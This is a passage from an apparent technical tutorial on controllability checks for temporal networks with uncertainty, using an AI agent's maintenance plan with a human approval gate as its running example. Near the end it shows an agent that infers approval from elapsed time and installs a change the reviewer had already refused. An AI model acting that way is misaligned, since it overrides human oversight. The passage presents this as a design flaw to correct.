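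The weak test is harder than the strong test even though the agent knows more, as the maintenance plan shows. The strong reduction combined a 40-minute preparation in one constraint with a 20-minute preparation in another, although no single night can have both. This is correct for a fixed timetable, because the same request time has to work on both kinds of night, so the algorithm can treat each constraint separately. An agent that knows the duration beforehand has to plan for only that one. The weak test must therefore find loops that are negative for one consistent set of durations, and it has to keep track of which bound each loop has already used.

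### Checking loops instead of combinations

Sumic and Vidal's algorithm avoids going through all the combinations in many networks. It looks at the loops in the original plan and treats each one as two paths that separate at one timepoint, meet again at another and share no timepoint in between. The agent has to make the two paths take the same total time, whatever the durations on them.

For each path, the algorithm computes two sums, the shortest total duration that the agent can guarantee and the longest. A requirement constraint with a range of 0 to 15 minutes adds 0 to the first sum and 15 to the second, because the agent can choose either. A contingent link adds its bounds the other way round. The link (Q, 5, 30, R) adds 30 to the first sum and 5 to the second, because the agent can't guarantee that a reply will take less than 30 minutes, or that it will take more than 5. The loop passes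 if the first sum for each path is no larger than the second sum for the other. Sumic and Vidal prove that a network is weakly controllable exactly when all its loops pass.

The maintenance plan has one loop, formed by two paths from S to K. The direct path can take anything from 0 to 75 minutes. The other runs through P, Q and R, and has a guaranteed shortest duration of 40 + 0 + 30 + 0 = 70 minutes and a guaranteed longest duration of 20 + 15 + 5 + 10 = 50 minutes. The plan passes because 70 is no more than 75 and 0 is no more than 50. If the slot closes at minute 65, the plan fails because 70 is more than 65, and the algorithm returns this loop as the reason. The designer then knows which limits conflict and can negotiate over the slot or the review time.

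To find the loops, the algorithm starts at each timepoint where paths separate and follows the plan forward. It discards some paths when another path is stricter, but keeps both if both contain contingent links. This is because the stricter path might share a timepoint with the other half of a failing loop, and then only the less strict path would reveal the failure. Sumic and Vidal say this restriction is why the efficient methods for the other two tests don't work for this one.

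They tested the algorithm on randomly generated, loosely connected networks of 20 to 1,000 timepoints. Between 10% and 30% of the timepoints had two or three outgoing constraints. They averaged the running time over 20 networks for each setting, with a limit of ten minutes and four gigabytes of memory. The new algorithm was clearly faster than the original one. With up to 20% contingent constraints, it was only slightly slower than Floyd-Warshall, a standard polynomial-time method for finding shortest paths. Above that share, it began to reach its limits.

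The algorithm's speed depends on how many loops it has to check. In the experiments, contingent links near the start of a plan increased that number. The new algorithm has no advantage over the old one in a network where every pair of timepoints is connected. The results for random networks don't show how it would perform on the plans of AI agents. A plan for a single change with a few tests and approvals has so few contingent links that even the original method would finish quickly. The difference in speed would matter more for a plan that coordinates many agents and reviewers.

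### When people know the durations beforehand

Weak controllability suits cases where the durations are uncertain during planning but known when the plan starts. Sumic and Vidal give the example of a health service that plans a week of patient visits before it knows which staff will make them. The weekly plan has to allow for a wide range of durations, but each day the service assigns the next day's teams and can then estimate the durations more precisely. The same can happen when one hospital department depends on another. Each keeps its timetable flexible during the weekly planning, then fixes it a day ahead and tells the others.

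A reviewer could work in this way too. The plan might allow 5 to 30 minutes for her answer, and on the morning of the change she might look at her other work and promise to take exactly 20. If every other duration is also known by then, the agent can put them all into an ordinary STN and calculate the day's timetable. If the plan has passed the test for weak controllability, such a timetable exists for any promise within the range. She may still break her promise, though, and if she hasn't yet seen the change, she may not know how long a careful review will take.

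In the maintenance plan, the reviewer's promise would not be enough to justify the weak test, because that test would assume the agent also knows how long the preparation will take, which nobody knows beforehand. The designer should enter the promised 20 minutes as a fixed duration and use the dynamic test for the rest.

A plan can pass the weak test and still fail in practice. The test shows that every night has a timetable that would have worked, but the agent may have to act before it can tell which night it is in. For example, if it has to book the reviewer before the preparation ends, there may be a good booking time for every possible preparation time and still no safe way to choose one. Bit-Monnot and Morris write that weak controllability "does not support a generally useful execution strategy".

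A failed weak test is much more informative. It means that for at least one set of durations no timetable works, even with perfect foresight, so better monitoring or a cleverer agent can't fix the plan. After an incident in which a reviewer ran out of time, investigators can use the same calculation by entering the durations that occurred and checking the resulting STN. A negative cycle means the limits were impossible to keep with those durations. If there is none, a workable timetable existed, although the agent may not have had the information to find it.

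### How the three tests are ordered

Strong controllability implies dynamic controllability. The dynamic definition requires the agent to make the same decision whenever it has seen the same things so far, and an agent with a fixed timetable meets this requirement because it makes the same decisions whatever it sees.

Dynamic controllability in turn implies weak controllability. In every situation, the dynamic strategy gives the agent times to act that keep every limit. Every situation's projection therefore has a solution, which is what weak controllability requires.

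Neither implication holds in reverse. The maintenance plan is dynamically but not strongly controllable, and the agent that has to book its reviewer early can have a plan that is weakly but not dynamically controllable. The three versions of the maintenance plan discussed so far give these results:

| Version of the plan | Strong | Dynamic | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot closes at minute 75, no limits on the age of results or approval | passes | passes | passes |
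| Slot closes at minute 75, with both limits | fails | passes | passes |
| Slot closes at minute 65, with both limits | fails | fails | fails |

The ordering can save work. If a plan passes the strong test, the designer needs no further test and has a timetable to give to the reviewer. If no schedule works for even one combination of durations, the plan can't be dynamically controllable. The algorithm in *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* uses this fact to stop early. It sets every contingent link to its longest duration and reports failure at once if the resulting STN has a negative cycle.

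For the 65-minute slot, that combination alone is enough to reject the plan. It would not reveal that people had too little time to recall the payment, because that conflict appears only when settlement is fast.

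## Dynamic controllability: deciding as events unfold, and how it is checked

Suppose the reviewer in the maintenance plan needs notice, so the agent has to book her exactly 30 minutes before it sends the request. The other limits stay the same. The preparation takes 20 to 40 minutes, and once it ends, the agent must send the request within 15 minutes.

If the preparation takes 20 minutes, the agent must send the request by minute 35, so it must book the reviewer by minute 5. If the preparation takes 40 minutes, the agent can't send the request before minute 40, so it can't book the reviewer before minute 10. The plan is weakly controllable because there is a workable timetable for both of these preparation times and every one in between. But at minute 5 the preparation is always still running, and the agent can't know how long it will take. Booking at minute 5 works for preparations of 20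 to 35 minutes, and booking at minute 10 works for those of 25 to 40. No single booking time works for all of them, so the plan isn't dynamically controllable.

If the reviewer needs only 15 minutes' notice, the agent has a safe strategy, which is to book her when the preparation ends or at minute 25, whichever comes first. If the preparation ends at minute 22, the agent books her then and sends the request at minute 37, exactly 15 minutes after the preparation ended. If the preparation is still running at minute 25, the agent books her anyway and sends the request at minute 40, by which time the preparation must have ended.

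### What a dynamic strategy may depend on

A situation is a full set of durations, and an *execution strategy* assigns a complete schedule to each situation. The strategy is *viable* if every schedule meets all the limits. A viable strategy could still depend on knowing durations in advance, so the definition of a *dynamic* strategy has to rule that out.

Morris, Muscettola and Vidal gave the standard definition in 2001. They defined the *pre-history* of an event as the durations of all contingent links that end before it. If a step the agent controls has the same pre-history in two situations, a dynamic strategy must schedule the step at the same time in both.

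Hunsberger's *Fixing the Semantics for Dynamic Controllability and Providing a More Practical Characterization* (2009) exposed a loophole in this definition with a counter-example. The same problem arises in the booking plan with 30 minutes' notice if an unrelated status message arrives between minutes 6 and 8. Suppose a strategy books the reviewer at minute 5 if the preparation will take at most 35 minutes, and at minute 10 otherwise. The agent could follow this strategy only by foreseeing the length of the preparation, yet the strategy satisfies the 2001 definition. A booking at minute 5 comes before the message, so its pre-history is empty, while the pre-history of a booking at minute 10 contains the message. Because the two pre-histories differ, the definition doesn't require the booking times to match.

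Hunsberger closed the loophole by defining pre-histories relative to a clock time. If the strategy takes a step at time k in one situation, it must take that step at time k in every other situation where the same links have ended before k, with the same durations. At minute 5 no link has ended on any night, so an agent that books at minute 5 on one night must do so every night. The 2001 algorithm already rejected the counter-example, so it could stay the same. The new definition required only small adjustments to the proof that the algorithm's rules are valid.

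Hunsberger also proved that the corrected definition is equivalent to a description closer to how an executor works. At each point, the agent makes one of two decisions:

- wait until some contingent link ends;
- if nothing happens before time t, take certain steps at time t.

The agent can decide again whenever something happens. With 15 minutes' notice, it would start with the decision "if nothing happens before minute 25, book the reviewer at minute 25". If the preparation ended at minute 22, it would replace this decision with a new one.

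Under Hunsberger's definition, the new decision has to take effect strictly after minute 22. Hunsberger and Posenato instead assume, as is common in this research, that the agent can react at the instant it observes an event. The plan with 15 minutes' notice passes only under their assumption. After a 20-minute preparation, the agent has to book the reviewer at exactly minute 20, because any later booking would make the request more than 15 minutes late. If the reviewer needed only 14 minutes' notice, the agent would have a minute to react, and the plan would pass under either definition.

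### Edges for the shortest and longest durations

Going through every possible strategy would be hopeless, so the checking algorithms work on a graph, as for an STN. If the agent controlled the preparation, the distance graph would have an edge from S to P with weight 40 and an edge back with weight −20. For a contingent link, the algorithms use two labelled edges with the bounds the other way round:

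- a *lower-case edge* from S to P, written p:20, for the possibility that the preparation takes its shortest time;
- an *upper-case edge* from P to S, written P:−40, for the possibility that it takes its longest time.

Going out along one edge and back along the other gives a total of −20. In an STN this would be a contradiction, but here it only means the preparation can't be both short and long on the same night. The labels record which weights depend on which possibility.

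The algorithms then derive new edges from pairs of existing ones. Morris and Muscettola introduced five rules for this in *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited*. Hunsberger and Posenato (2021), in *A note on speeding up DC-checking for STNUs*, give them in this form for an agent that can react instantly:

| Rule | Existing edges | Condition | New edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Case | X to Y, weight v; Y to W, weight w | none | X to W, weight v + w |
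| Upper Case | X to Y, weight v; Y to A, weight C:w | none | X to A, weight C:(v + w) |
| Lower Case | A to C, weight c:x; C to X, weight w | w < 0 | A to X, weight x + w |
| Cross Case | A to C, weight c:x; C to D, weight K:w | w < 0, and K is a different event from C | A to D, weight K:(x + w) |
| Label Removal | X to A, weight C:w; A to C, weight c:x | w ≥ −x | X to A, weight w |

Let B be the booking. With 30 minutes' notice, the graph has an edge from B to Q with weight 30 and an edge back with weight −30. The rules then find the conflict in five steps:

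1. The edges from P to Q (15) and from Q to B (−30) combine under No Case into an edge from P to B with weight −15. The booking must come at least 15 minutes before the preparation ends.
2. Lower Case combines this edge with p:20 into an edge from S to B with weight 5. The booking must come by minute 5.
3. The edges from B to Q (30) and from Q to P (0) combine under No Case into an edge from B to P with weight 30. The preparation must end within 30 minutes of the booking.
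4. Upper Case combines this edge with P:−40 into an edge from B to S with weight P:−10. While the preparation is still running, the booking can't come before minute 10.
5. Label Removal turns this into an ordinary edge with weight −10, because the preparation can't end before minute 20 and so is always still running at minute 10.

The edges from S to B and back now form a cycle of length 5 − 10 = −5, so the plan fails by five minutes.

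The Lower Case rule applies only when w is negative, that is, when the agent has to act before the uncertain step ends. The agent can't yet know the step's duration, so it has to allow for the shortest one. If w is zero or more, an agent that reacts instantly can wait for the step to end before acting.

The Cross Case rule deals with two uncertain durations at once. *Efficient Execution of Dynamically Controllable Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger, 2015) gives an example with one link of 2 to 9 time units and another of 3 to 7, where the first may end at most 2 units after the second. The agent controls when the second link starts, but not when either link ends. In the worst case, the first link takes 9 units and the second only 3. The agent therefore has to wait until 4 units after the first link starts before starting the second, unless the first has already ended.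 The rule doesn't apply to the two labelled edges of a single link, because one duration can't be at its minimum and maximum at once.

### Waits

With 15 minutes' notice, the same steps give a different result. The weights of the edges from P to Q (15) and from Q to B (−15) add up to 0, so the agent may book as late as the end of the preparation, and Lower Case doesn't apply. The edge from B to P has weight 15, and Upper Case combines it with P:−40 into an edge from B to S with weight P:−25. The label stays this time because −25 is less than −20. If the preparation ends before minute 25, the agent can book the reviewer at that point.

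An edge of this kind is a *wait*, a derived rule of the form "delay this step until event C happens or t minutes have passed, whichever comes first". Here, the agent delays the booking until the preparation ends or 25 minutes have passed. A wait involves three timepoints (the booking, the end of the preparation and the start), so a single difference constraint can't express it.

An agent that books as soon as the wait allows will always book between minutes 20 and 25 and send the request between minutes 35 and 40. The length of the preparation varies by 20 minutes, but before the night begins the reviewer can know to within five minutes when the agent will send the request.

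In the rules, the assumption of instant reaction affects only whether Lower Case applies when w = 0. Hunsberger's version, for an agent that can react only after an event, does apply in that case. It would add an edge from S to B with weight 20. Together with the wait, this edge forms a cycle of length 20 − 25 = −5, so the plan fails.

### The cycle that decides the test

In the five-step calculation, the rules shortened a longer cycle in the original graph. That cycle runs from S through P, Q, B, Q and P back to S, with weights 20, 15, −30, 30, 0 and −40, which also add up to −5. A path is *semi-reducible* if the rules can transform it into a path without lower-case edges. The main theorem is that an STNU is dynamically controllable exactly when its graph has no *semi-reducible negative cycle*.

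The theorem developed from Morris's *A Structural Characterization of Temporal Dynamic Controllability* (2006). Hunsberger later proved it from the basic definitions, because earlier proofs relied on the 2001 algorithm and left gaps.

To prove that such a cycle rules out a safe strategy, Hunsberger shows that any dynamic strategy that satisfies the existing edges also satisfies each new one. For the Lower Case rule, Hunsberger compares two situations that differ in only one duration. Suppose preparation takes 20 minutes on one night and 40 minutes on another. A dynamic strategy has to act identically on both nights until minute 20, when the shorter preparation ends. Any booking before then happens at the same minute on both nights, so it has to satisfy the limits of both. If the rules lead to a negative cycle, the strategy would have to satisfy constraints that add up to the impossible "0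 is at most −5".

For the converse, Hunsberger constructs a strategy that updates the shortest semi-reducible paths after each event and uses them to choose the next step. If the graph has no semi-reducible negative cycle, this strategy satisfies every limit.

A negative cycle that isn't semi-reducible doesn't stop a plan from being dynamically controllable. The maintenance plan without any booking has a cycle from S through P, Q and P back to S with the weights 20, 15, 0 and −40. This also adds up to −5, and it is the same conflict that made the plan fail the strong test. The lower-case edge from S to P can be eliminated only if the path onwards from P reaches a negative total. The total is 15 at Q and still 15 on the return to P. The next edge is the preparation's own upper-case edge, which Cross Case excludes, so the lower-case edge can't be eliminated. The cycle combines a short preparation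 with a long one, but the agent sends the request after the preparation has ended, when it knows which of the two happened.

The booking changes where that total goes:

| Notice for the reviewer | Total from P to B | Length of the cycle | Result with instant reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | −5 | passes |
| 16 minutes | −1 | −5 | fails |
| 30 minutes | −15 | −5 | fails |

The plan falls short by the same five minutes whether the notice is 16 minutes or 30. If the notice is longer than 15 minutes, the agent has to book the reviewer before even the shortest preparation could end. It has nothing to react to when it books, so the times of the booking and the request are effectively fixed, and the plan fails for the same reason as in the strong test.

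The dynamic test is therefore between the strong and weak tests in strictness. The strong test can combine a duration's shortest and longest values anywhere, while the weak test never combines them within a loop. The dynamic test combines them only where the agent has to act before it learns the duration.

These cycles can also be much longer than those in an STN, where an algorithm need only look for loops that visit no timepoint twice. The booking cycle visits P and Q twice. Hunsberger and Posenato note that a semi-reducible negative cycle may have to repeat edges, in the worst case exponentially many times, even when it contains no smaller cycle of the same kind. Checking algorithms avoid writing out such cycles by adding derived edges to the graph, each replacing a whole path.

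### How the algorithms became faster

The 2001 algorithm by Morris, Muscettola and Vidal, which already used waits, repeatedly tightened the limits between three timepoints at a time until nothing changed or the limits ruled out part of a contingent link's range. Computer scientists call it *pseudo-polynomial* because the known bound on the number of rounds depended on the size of the numbers in the plan. Expressing the maintenance plan in milliseconds rather than minutes would make every number 60,000 times larger and raise the bound accordingly, without changing the plan.

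Morris and Muscettola removed this dependence in 2005 with *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited*, which introduced the labelled edges and a limit on the number of rounds. The labelled graph of a network with n timepoints and k contingent links has at most n² + nk + k edges. If the algorithm is still tightening edges after that many rounds, some edge must have tightened as a result of its own earlier tightening. The process would then continue until no possible times were left, so the algorithm can stop and report failure. For the booking plan, with six timepoints and two contingent links, the limit is 50 rounds. Each round takes O(n³) steps, so the total is O(n⁵).

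*Classical Dynamic Controllability* (2014) proved that the 2001 method, with a small change, needs only O(n⁴) steps, because it can stop earlier than its inventors had realized.

By then, Morris had reached O(n⁴) in another way. The 2006 algorithm follows paths forwards from the end of each contingent link to find ways to eliminate the lower-case edges. Eliminating one edge may require eliminating another first, and this nesting can be up to k levels deep. The right order isn't known in advance, so the algorithm may have to go through all the lower-case edges k times.

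Morris (2014), in *Dynamic Controllability and Dispatchability Relationships*, reduced the bound to O(n³) by reversing the direction. The algorithm works backwards from negative edges, which usually represent minimum delays. If it meets another unprocessed negative edge, it pauses to process that one first, so it finds the right order as it goes. If these interruptions form a cycle, the plan fails the check.

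In 2018, Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi published RUL−, named after its three rules (Relax, Upper and Lower). It also works backwards, but only from the upper-case edges. Each contingent link has one such edge, and most plans have far fewer contingent links than timepoints. With n timepoints, m constraints and k contingent links, the algorithm takes O(mn + k²n + kn log n) steps.

| Algorithm | Main change | Worst case |
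|---|---|---|
| Morris, Muscettola and Vidal, 2001 | derives waits from groups of three timepoints | pseudo-polynomial in the original analysis |
| Morris and Muscettola, 2005 | labelled edges and a limit on the number of rounds | O(n⁵) |
| Morris, 2006 | eliminates lower-case edges, working forwards | O(n⁴) |
| Morris, 2014 | eliminates negative edges, working backwards | O(n³) |
| RUL−, 2018 | eliminates only the upper-case edges | O(mn + k²n + kn log n) |
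| RUL2021 | adds fewer edges and resumes after interruptions | same as RUL− |

The gain is largest for plans with few constraints and few uncertain steps. With 1,000 timepoints, 3,000 constraints and 30 contingent links, n³ is a billion, while the formula for RUL− gives about 4 million. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't translate directly into seconds. If nearly every pair of timepoints has a constraint, or if the number of contingent links grows in proportion to the number of timepoints, the formula for RUL− also grows as n³.

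### RUL2021 step by step

Hunsberger and Posenato then rewrote RUL− to do less work, and later named the new version RUL2021. For each contingent link, it uses the difference between the longest and shortest durations, here called the *spread*. The preparation has a spread of 20 minutes and the reply a spread of 25. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the graph of ordinary and lower-case edges and runs the Bellman-Ford algorithm to look for a negative cycle. If there is none, the result also lets it use a faster shortest-path method in the later steps, despite the negative weights.
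2. It picks a contingent link from A to C with a longest duration of y. Starting at C, it moves backwards along the ordinary and lower-case edges and records the shortest distance d from each timepoint to C.
3. It continues past a timepoint only if d is smaller than the spread. If such a timepoint is the start of another contingent link that it has yet to process, it pauses, processes that link and then resumes where it stopped.
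4. If it has found a loop from C back to C that is shorter than the spread, it makes an extra check for a hidden conflict.
5. For each timepoint X whose distance d is at least the spread, it adds a *bypass edge* from X to A with weight d − y. This edge does the work of the path from X through C and the upper-case edge.
6. It checks whether the new edges create a negative cycle. If not, it moves on to the next contingent link. The plan passes once all the links are done.

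The threshold equals the spread, y − x, because of the Label Removal rule. The Upper Case rule would give the new edge the weight C:(d − y), and Label Removal can remove the label exactly when d − y ≥ −x, or equivalently d ≥ y − x. Below the threshold, the edge keeps its label and is only a wait, which RUL2021 doesn't need to add to the graph.

Suppose the algorithm begins with the preparation in the booking plan with 30 minutes' notice. The initial search finds no negative cycle. The algorithm then moves backwards from P and reaches Q at distance 0. Q is the start of the reviewer's reply, so the algorithm pauses to process that link.

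The algorithm moves backwards from R, reaching K at distance 0 and then S at distance 75. Since 75 is more than the reply's spread of 25, it adds a bypass edge from S to Q with weight 75 − 30 = 45. This edge means the agent must send the request by minute 45, the same limit we found earlier by considering the slowest possible reply.

The algorithm then returns to the preparation and continues from Q. It reaches B at distance 30, which is more than the preparation's spread of 20, so it adds a bypass edge from B to S with weight 30 − 40 = −10. The edges from S through P, Q and B back to S now have weights 20, 15, −30 and −10, which add up to −5, so the plan fails the check.

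RUL2021 can detect failure in three ways:

- **A negative cycle among the ordinary, lower-case and bypass edges.** The booking plan with 30 minutes' notice fails in this way. A safe strategy would have to satisfy all these edges on a night when every duration is at its shortest.
- **A cycle of interruptions.** Suppose two reviewers each take 5 to 30 minutes to answer, and each must have the other's answer within 10 minutes of receiving her own request. While processing one reply, the algorithm reaches the start of the other, and from there it comes back to the start of the first. If both reviewers take 30 minutes, each request would have to go out at least 20 minutes after the other.
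- **A loop back to the end of the contingent link, combined with a negative path forwards.** With 16 minutes' notice, B is only 16 minutes from P, which is below the spread, so the algorithm adds no bypass edge from B. But it does find a loop of length 15 from P through Q and back to P. It therefore searches forwards from P and gets a total of 15 − 16 = −1 at B. The agent has to book the reviewer before the preparation ends, and the plan fails.

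Loops of the last kind are often harmless. With 15 minutes' notice, the forward total at B is 0, so the plan passes. The reply and the commit also form a loop, of length 10, but no path forwards from the reply has negative length.

RUL2021 is faster than RUL− mainly because it adds fewer edges. In one small example, RUL− computes and inserts ten edges to process a single contingent link, while RUL2021 computes six and inserts one. RUL− also restarts its work on a link after each interruption. The extra check for loops takes some time, but Hunsberger and Posenato expected RUL2021 to need it only rarely.

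They compared RUL2021 with RUL− and Morris's 2014 algorithm on random networks modelled on business processes, in which five agents each carry out a sequence of tasks and have to coordinate. The networks had 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 or 2,500 timepoints, and a tenth as many contingent links. By their formula, the largest had about 15,750 edges on average. For each size, they generated 200 dynamically controllable networks and 200 that weren't. RUL2021 was about ten times faster than the existing algorithms. They don't expect anyone to improve on its worst-case bound.

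A maintenance plan with a few approvals is hundreds of times smaller than these test networks, so any of the polynomial algorithms should be fast enough. Speed matters more when a planner compares many candidate plans, or when one network covers many agents and reviewers. Passing the check shows only that a safe strategy exists. The executor still has to decide when to take each step as events occur during the night.

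## When the agent learns of events late or early

The dynamic test assumes that the agent sees each event the moment it happens, but approvals seldom reach the agent that promptly. The reviewer clicks "approve" on a web page, the page puts a message in a queue, and the agent finds the message the next time it checks the queue. If the agent checks every four minutes, it may not learn until minute 70 that she answered at minute 66. The test can also be too strict, because an agent sometimes knows how long a step will take well before the step ends. The test may then reject a plan that would work.

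### When every delay is known

*Delay Controllability* (Bhargava, Muise and colleagues, 2018) adds a *delay function* γ to the STNU. For each contingent timepoint C, γ(C) is the time between the event and the agent learning of it. A network is *fixed-delay controllable* if the agent can keep every limit even though it learns of each event after that delay.

The check uses the same labelled edges as the dynamic test but changes one condition. In the dynamic test, the Lower Case and Cross Case rules, which eliminate the edge for a step's shortest duration, apply only if the next edge has a weight below 0. Here, they apply if the weight is below the delay, γ(C). If the delay is zero, the check is the same as the dynamic test. If the delay is infinite, the condition always holds, so the rules can combine a step's shortest and longest durations anywhere in a loop. The check is then the same as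 the strong test, as expected for an agent that never learns when anything happened.

The maintenance plan falls between these extremes. The dynamic test ignores its negative loop through P and Q because the edge from P to Q has weight 15, which isn't below 0. If the agent hears about the end of the preparation more than 15 minutes after it happens, 15 is below γ(P) and the plan fails. With a delay of exactly 15 minutes, the plan still passes. The agent hears of a 20-minute preparation at minute 35 and sends the request at once. If it has heard nothing by minute 40, it sends the request then, because the preparation takes at most 40 minutes. By the same calculation, the plan also passes if the reviewer's answer reaches the agent up to 10 minutes late.

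A designer can also look for the longest delays that a plan tolerates. Bhargava, Muise and colleagues, in *Managing Communication Costs under Temporal Uncertainty*, describe a search for these delays, with robots in mind such as underwater vehicles, which use battery power whenever they send a message. The search starts with infinite delays, which require no messages. Each time the check finds a negative cycle, the search shortens one of the delays responsible, just enough to make the cycle harmless. For the maintenance plan, it would stop at 15 minutes for the preparation and 10 for the answer. Sometimes shortening any one of several delays would fix the same cycle. On random networks, always choosing the fix that added least to the communication cost gave a total within 1.5% of the optimum on average, and ran much faster than the method that guarantees the optimum. Some events may not be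 worth observing at all. Bit-Monnot, Ghallab and Ingrand (2016), in *Which Contingent Events to Observe for the Dynamic Controllability of a Plan*, give an algorithm that selects which events the agent should watch, using extra sensing actions, to make a plan controllable.

### When the delay varies

Queues and polling rarely produce the same delay twice. An agent that looks every four minutes learns of an event between zero and four minutes late, and can't tell which. Bhargava, Muise and Williams, in *Variable-Delay Controllability*, therefore give each contingent timepoint a range of delays, from g− to g+. They check such a network by transforming it into one with fixed delays. For a step that takes between a and b, the transformation works as follows:

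1. If g− and g+ are equal, the delay is already fixed and nothing changes. If g+ is infinite, the agent may never learn of the event, so its delay in the new network is infinite.
2. If b − a ≤ g+ − g−, the delay varies at least as much as the step itself. The event becomes unobservable, which again means an infinite delay.
3. Otherwise, the step's range becomes [a + g+, b + g−], and the agent sees its end immediately.
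4. For each event changed in step 3, the limits attached to it shift too. If a later action had to come between u and v after the event, the new limits are u − g− and v − g+. If the event had to come between u and v after some other timepoint, they are u + g+ and v + g−.

The second rule covers notices from which the agent might learn nothing. Suppose the agent knows from the start that the preparation will take 20 to 40 minutes, and that the notice of its end will arrive 0 to 20 minutes late. If the notice arrives at minute 40, the preparation could have taken 20 minutes and the message another 20, or the preparation could have taken 40 minutes and the message arrived instantly. The agent therefore knows no more about how long the preparation took than it did before it started.

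The third rule gives a range narrower than the range of times at which the news can arrive. For example, the reviewer answers 5 to 30 minutes after the request, and the answer reaches the agent up to 4 minutes later. The agent can therefore see it anywhere from 5 to 34 minutes after the request, but the rule gives 9 to 30. The rule leaves out the earliest and latest times because the agent can then work out more precisely when the reviewer answered. If the agent sees the answer after 6 minutes, the answer is at most one minute old, since the reviewer never takes less than 5. If it sees the answer after 33 minutes, the reviewer must have replied between minutes 29 and 30. The answer can be any age from 0 to 4 minutes only if the agent sees it between minutes 9 and 30, and a plan that works in these cases also works in the easier ones.

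| | General form | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original duration | a to b | 5 to 30 minutes |
| Delay before the agent learns of it | g− to g+ | 0 to 4 minutes |
| Duration in the new network | a + g+ to b + g− | 9 to 30 minutes |
| Time allowed for the next action, originally u to v | u − g− to v − g+ | 0 to 10 minutes becomes 0 to 6 |

The last row allows for an approval that is already four minutes old when the agent sees it and so expires six minutes later.

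The transformation goes through the network once, in O(m + n) steps for n timepoints and m constraints. The fixed-delay check takes O(n³) steps, so the whole test does too, which is no slower than Morris's 2014 algorithm for the dynamic test.

When the agent runs the plan, news of an event can arrive outside the narrower range. If it arrives before a + g+, the agent waits until a + g+ and acts as though the news had just arrived. If it hasn't arrived by b + g−, the agent acts as though it had. Pittman (2023), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Decision Making Under Uncertain Communication*, later built a scheduler for uncertain delays and demonstrated it in the laboratory on a scenario inspired by human spaceflight.

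A simpler method is to pick one representative delay for each event and use the fixed-delay check. Bhargava, Muise and Williams tested this on 1,000 random networks, each with ten contingent links. Their own test accepted 267 networks and rejected 733. The simpler method never rejected a controllable network, but it accepted some uncontrollable ones. Using the shortest delay, it wrongly accepted 289 of the 733, or 39%. Using the midpoint, it accepted 33 (4.5%), and using the longest, 21 (about 3%). When they made the delays much longer and more variable, the error rate with the longest delay rose to 5.2%.

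Planning for the longest delay isn't always safe, although *Managing Communication Costs under Temporal Uncertainty* recommends it as sufficient for a guarantee. An agent can subtract a long delay that never varies, but a varying delay can make the timing impossible. Suppose an action has to come 8 to 10 minutes after an event. If the news always takes four minutes to arrive, the agent waits another four to six. If the news takes anywhere from zero to four minutes, the agent has to wait at least eight minutes in case the news is fresh and at most six in case it is four minutes old, and it can't do both.

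Accurate timestamps remove this problem, because the agent can hold every message until four minutes after the event and behave as if all delays were four minutes. For approval systems that record when the reviewer clicked, assuming the longest delay is therefore safe as far as timing goes.

### An approval that has not arrived

The maintenance plan easily passes the variable-delay test when the answer arrives up to four minutes late. In the new network, the preparation takes at most 40 minutes and the answer at most 30, so the agent commits by minute 70, as it did when answers arrived instantly.

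This result depends on the second adjustment. Suppose the agent finishes preparing at minute 40 and immediately sends its request. The reviewer studies the change for 29 minutes and refuses it at minute 69, but her refusal doesn't reach the agent until minute 73. At minute 70 the agent has received no answer. It knows that she always answers within 30 minutes, so it concludes that she has answered and installs the change.

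The agent has kept every limit in the network, including K − R ≥ 0, which requires only that the commit come after the reply. The papers on delay are about coordinating actions, where it is often enough to know that something has happened. For example, if a lock on a file always expires within 30 minutes, an agent can safely use the file after 30 minutes without confirmation. At an approval gate, however, the agent needs to know the content of the reply, which it can't work out from durations.

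The modeller should therefore make the delivery of the answer the event that the agent waits for. Let D be the moment when the answer reaches the agent. It comes 5 to 34 minutes after the request, so the contingent link becomes (Q, 5, 34, D). The gate becomes K − D ≥ 0. Because the approval may already be four minutes old, the agent has to commit within six minutes of D. The agent sees D as it happens, so the ordinary dynamic test applies:

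| What the agent waits for | Latest safe request | Latest commit if it asks and commits as soon as it can |
|---|---|---|
| The reply, seen instantly | minute 45 | minute 70 |
| The reply, up to 4 minutes late, with the variable-delay test | minute 45 | minute 70, possibly without having seen the answer |
| The delivery of the reply | minute 41 | minute 74 |

The plan still passes, but with one minute to spare instead of five. After a 40-minute preparation, the agent can delay its request by only a minute.

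The same applies to the test results, which the agent must receive before it can send them to the reviewer. If it polls the test system as well, the two delays together can't exceed five minutes. If it allows four minutes for the answer, it must check for the results at least once a minute. The earlier search, which considered only when events happen, would have allowed 15 minutes for the results and 10 for the answer.

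Timeouts must also allow for message delays. If the executor stops waiting 30 minutes after the request, it will miss some answers that the reviewer gave in time. If silence means "proceed", the agent can even override a refusal that is already on its way. With a total delay of four minutes, the executor should wait 34 minutes, or the reviewer should know that she has only 26.

### Learning a duration before the step ends

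An agent can also learn in advance when an event will happen. A shop may promise delivery in four to six weeks and announce the exact date within the first week. The customer doesn't control the date, but can then plan something for exactly two days before it. The dynamic test would reject that plan, because it assumes that the customer learns the date only when the parcel arrives.

*Extending Dynamic Controllability to Agile Controllability in Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainties* (Posenato, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced a timepoint for such announcements, called an *oracle*. Each oracle belongs to one contingent link, and when it happens, the agent learns how long that link will last. A network is *agilely controllable* if the agent has a safe strategy that uses only the durations it has observed or learned from oracles so far. In the paper's hospital example, patients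 exercise for 20 to 30 days before surgery, and staff have to stop monitoring them one to two hours before the exercises end. They can do this if someone settles the length of the programme at least two hours before its end.

The booking variant of the maintenance plan, in which the reviewer needs exactly 30 minutes' notice, has the same structure because the agent has to book her 15 to 30 minutes before the preparation ends. If the agent learns the preparation time from an oracle by minute 5, it can book at minute 5 when the preparation will take at most 35 minutes and at minute 10 otherwise. Learning it at minute 6 would be too late for a 20-minute preparation, which requires booking by minute 5.

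The agent might get this information by counting the records it has to convert. The model assumes that the oracle is exact, but here an estimate would do, provided it is never wrong by more than five minutes. The agent would book at minute 5 if the estimate was 30 minutes or less, and at minute 10 if it was more. Both booking times work for preparations of 25 to 35 minutes, so either choice tolerates the error. (An oracle for the reviewer's answer would reveal when she will reply but not what she will say, so the agent would still have to wait for the approval itself.)

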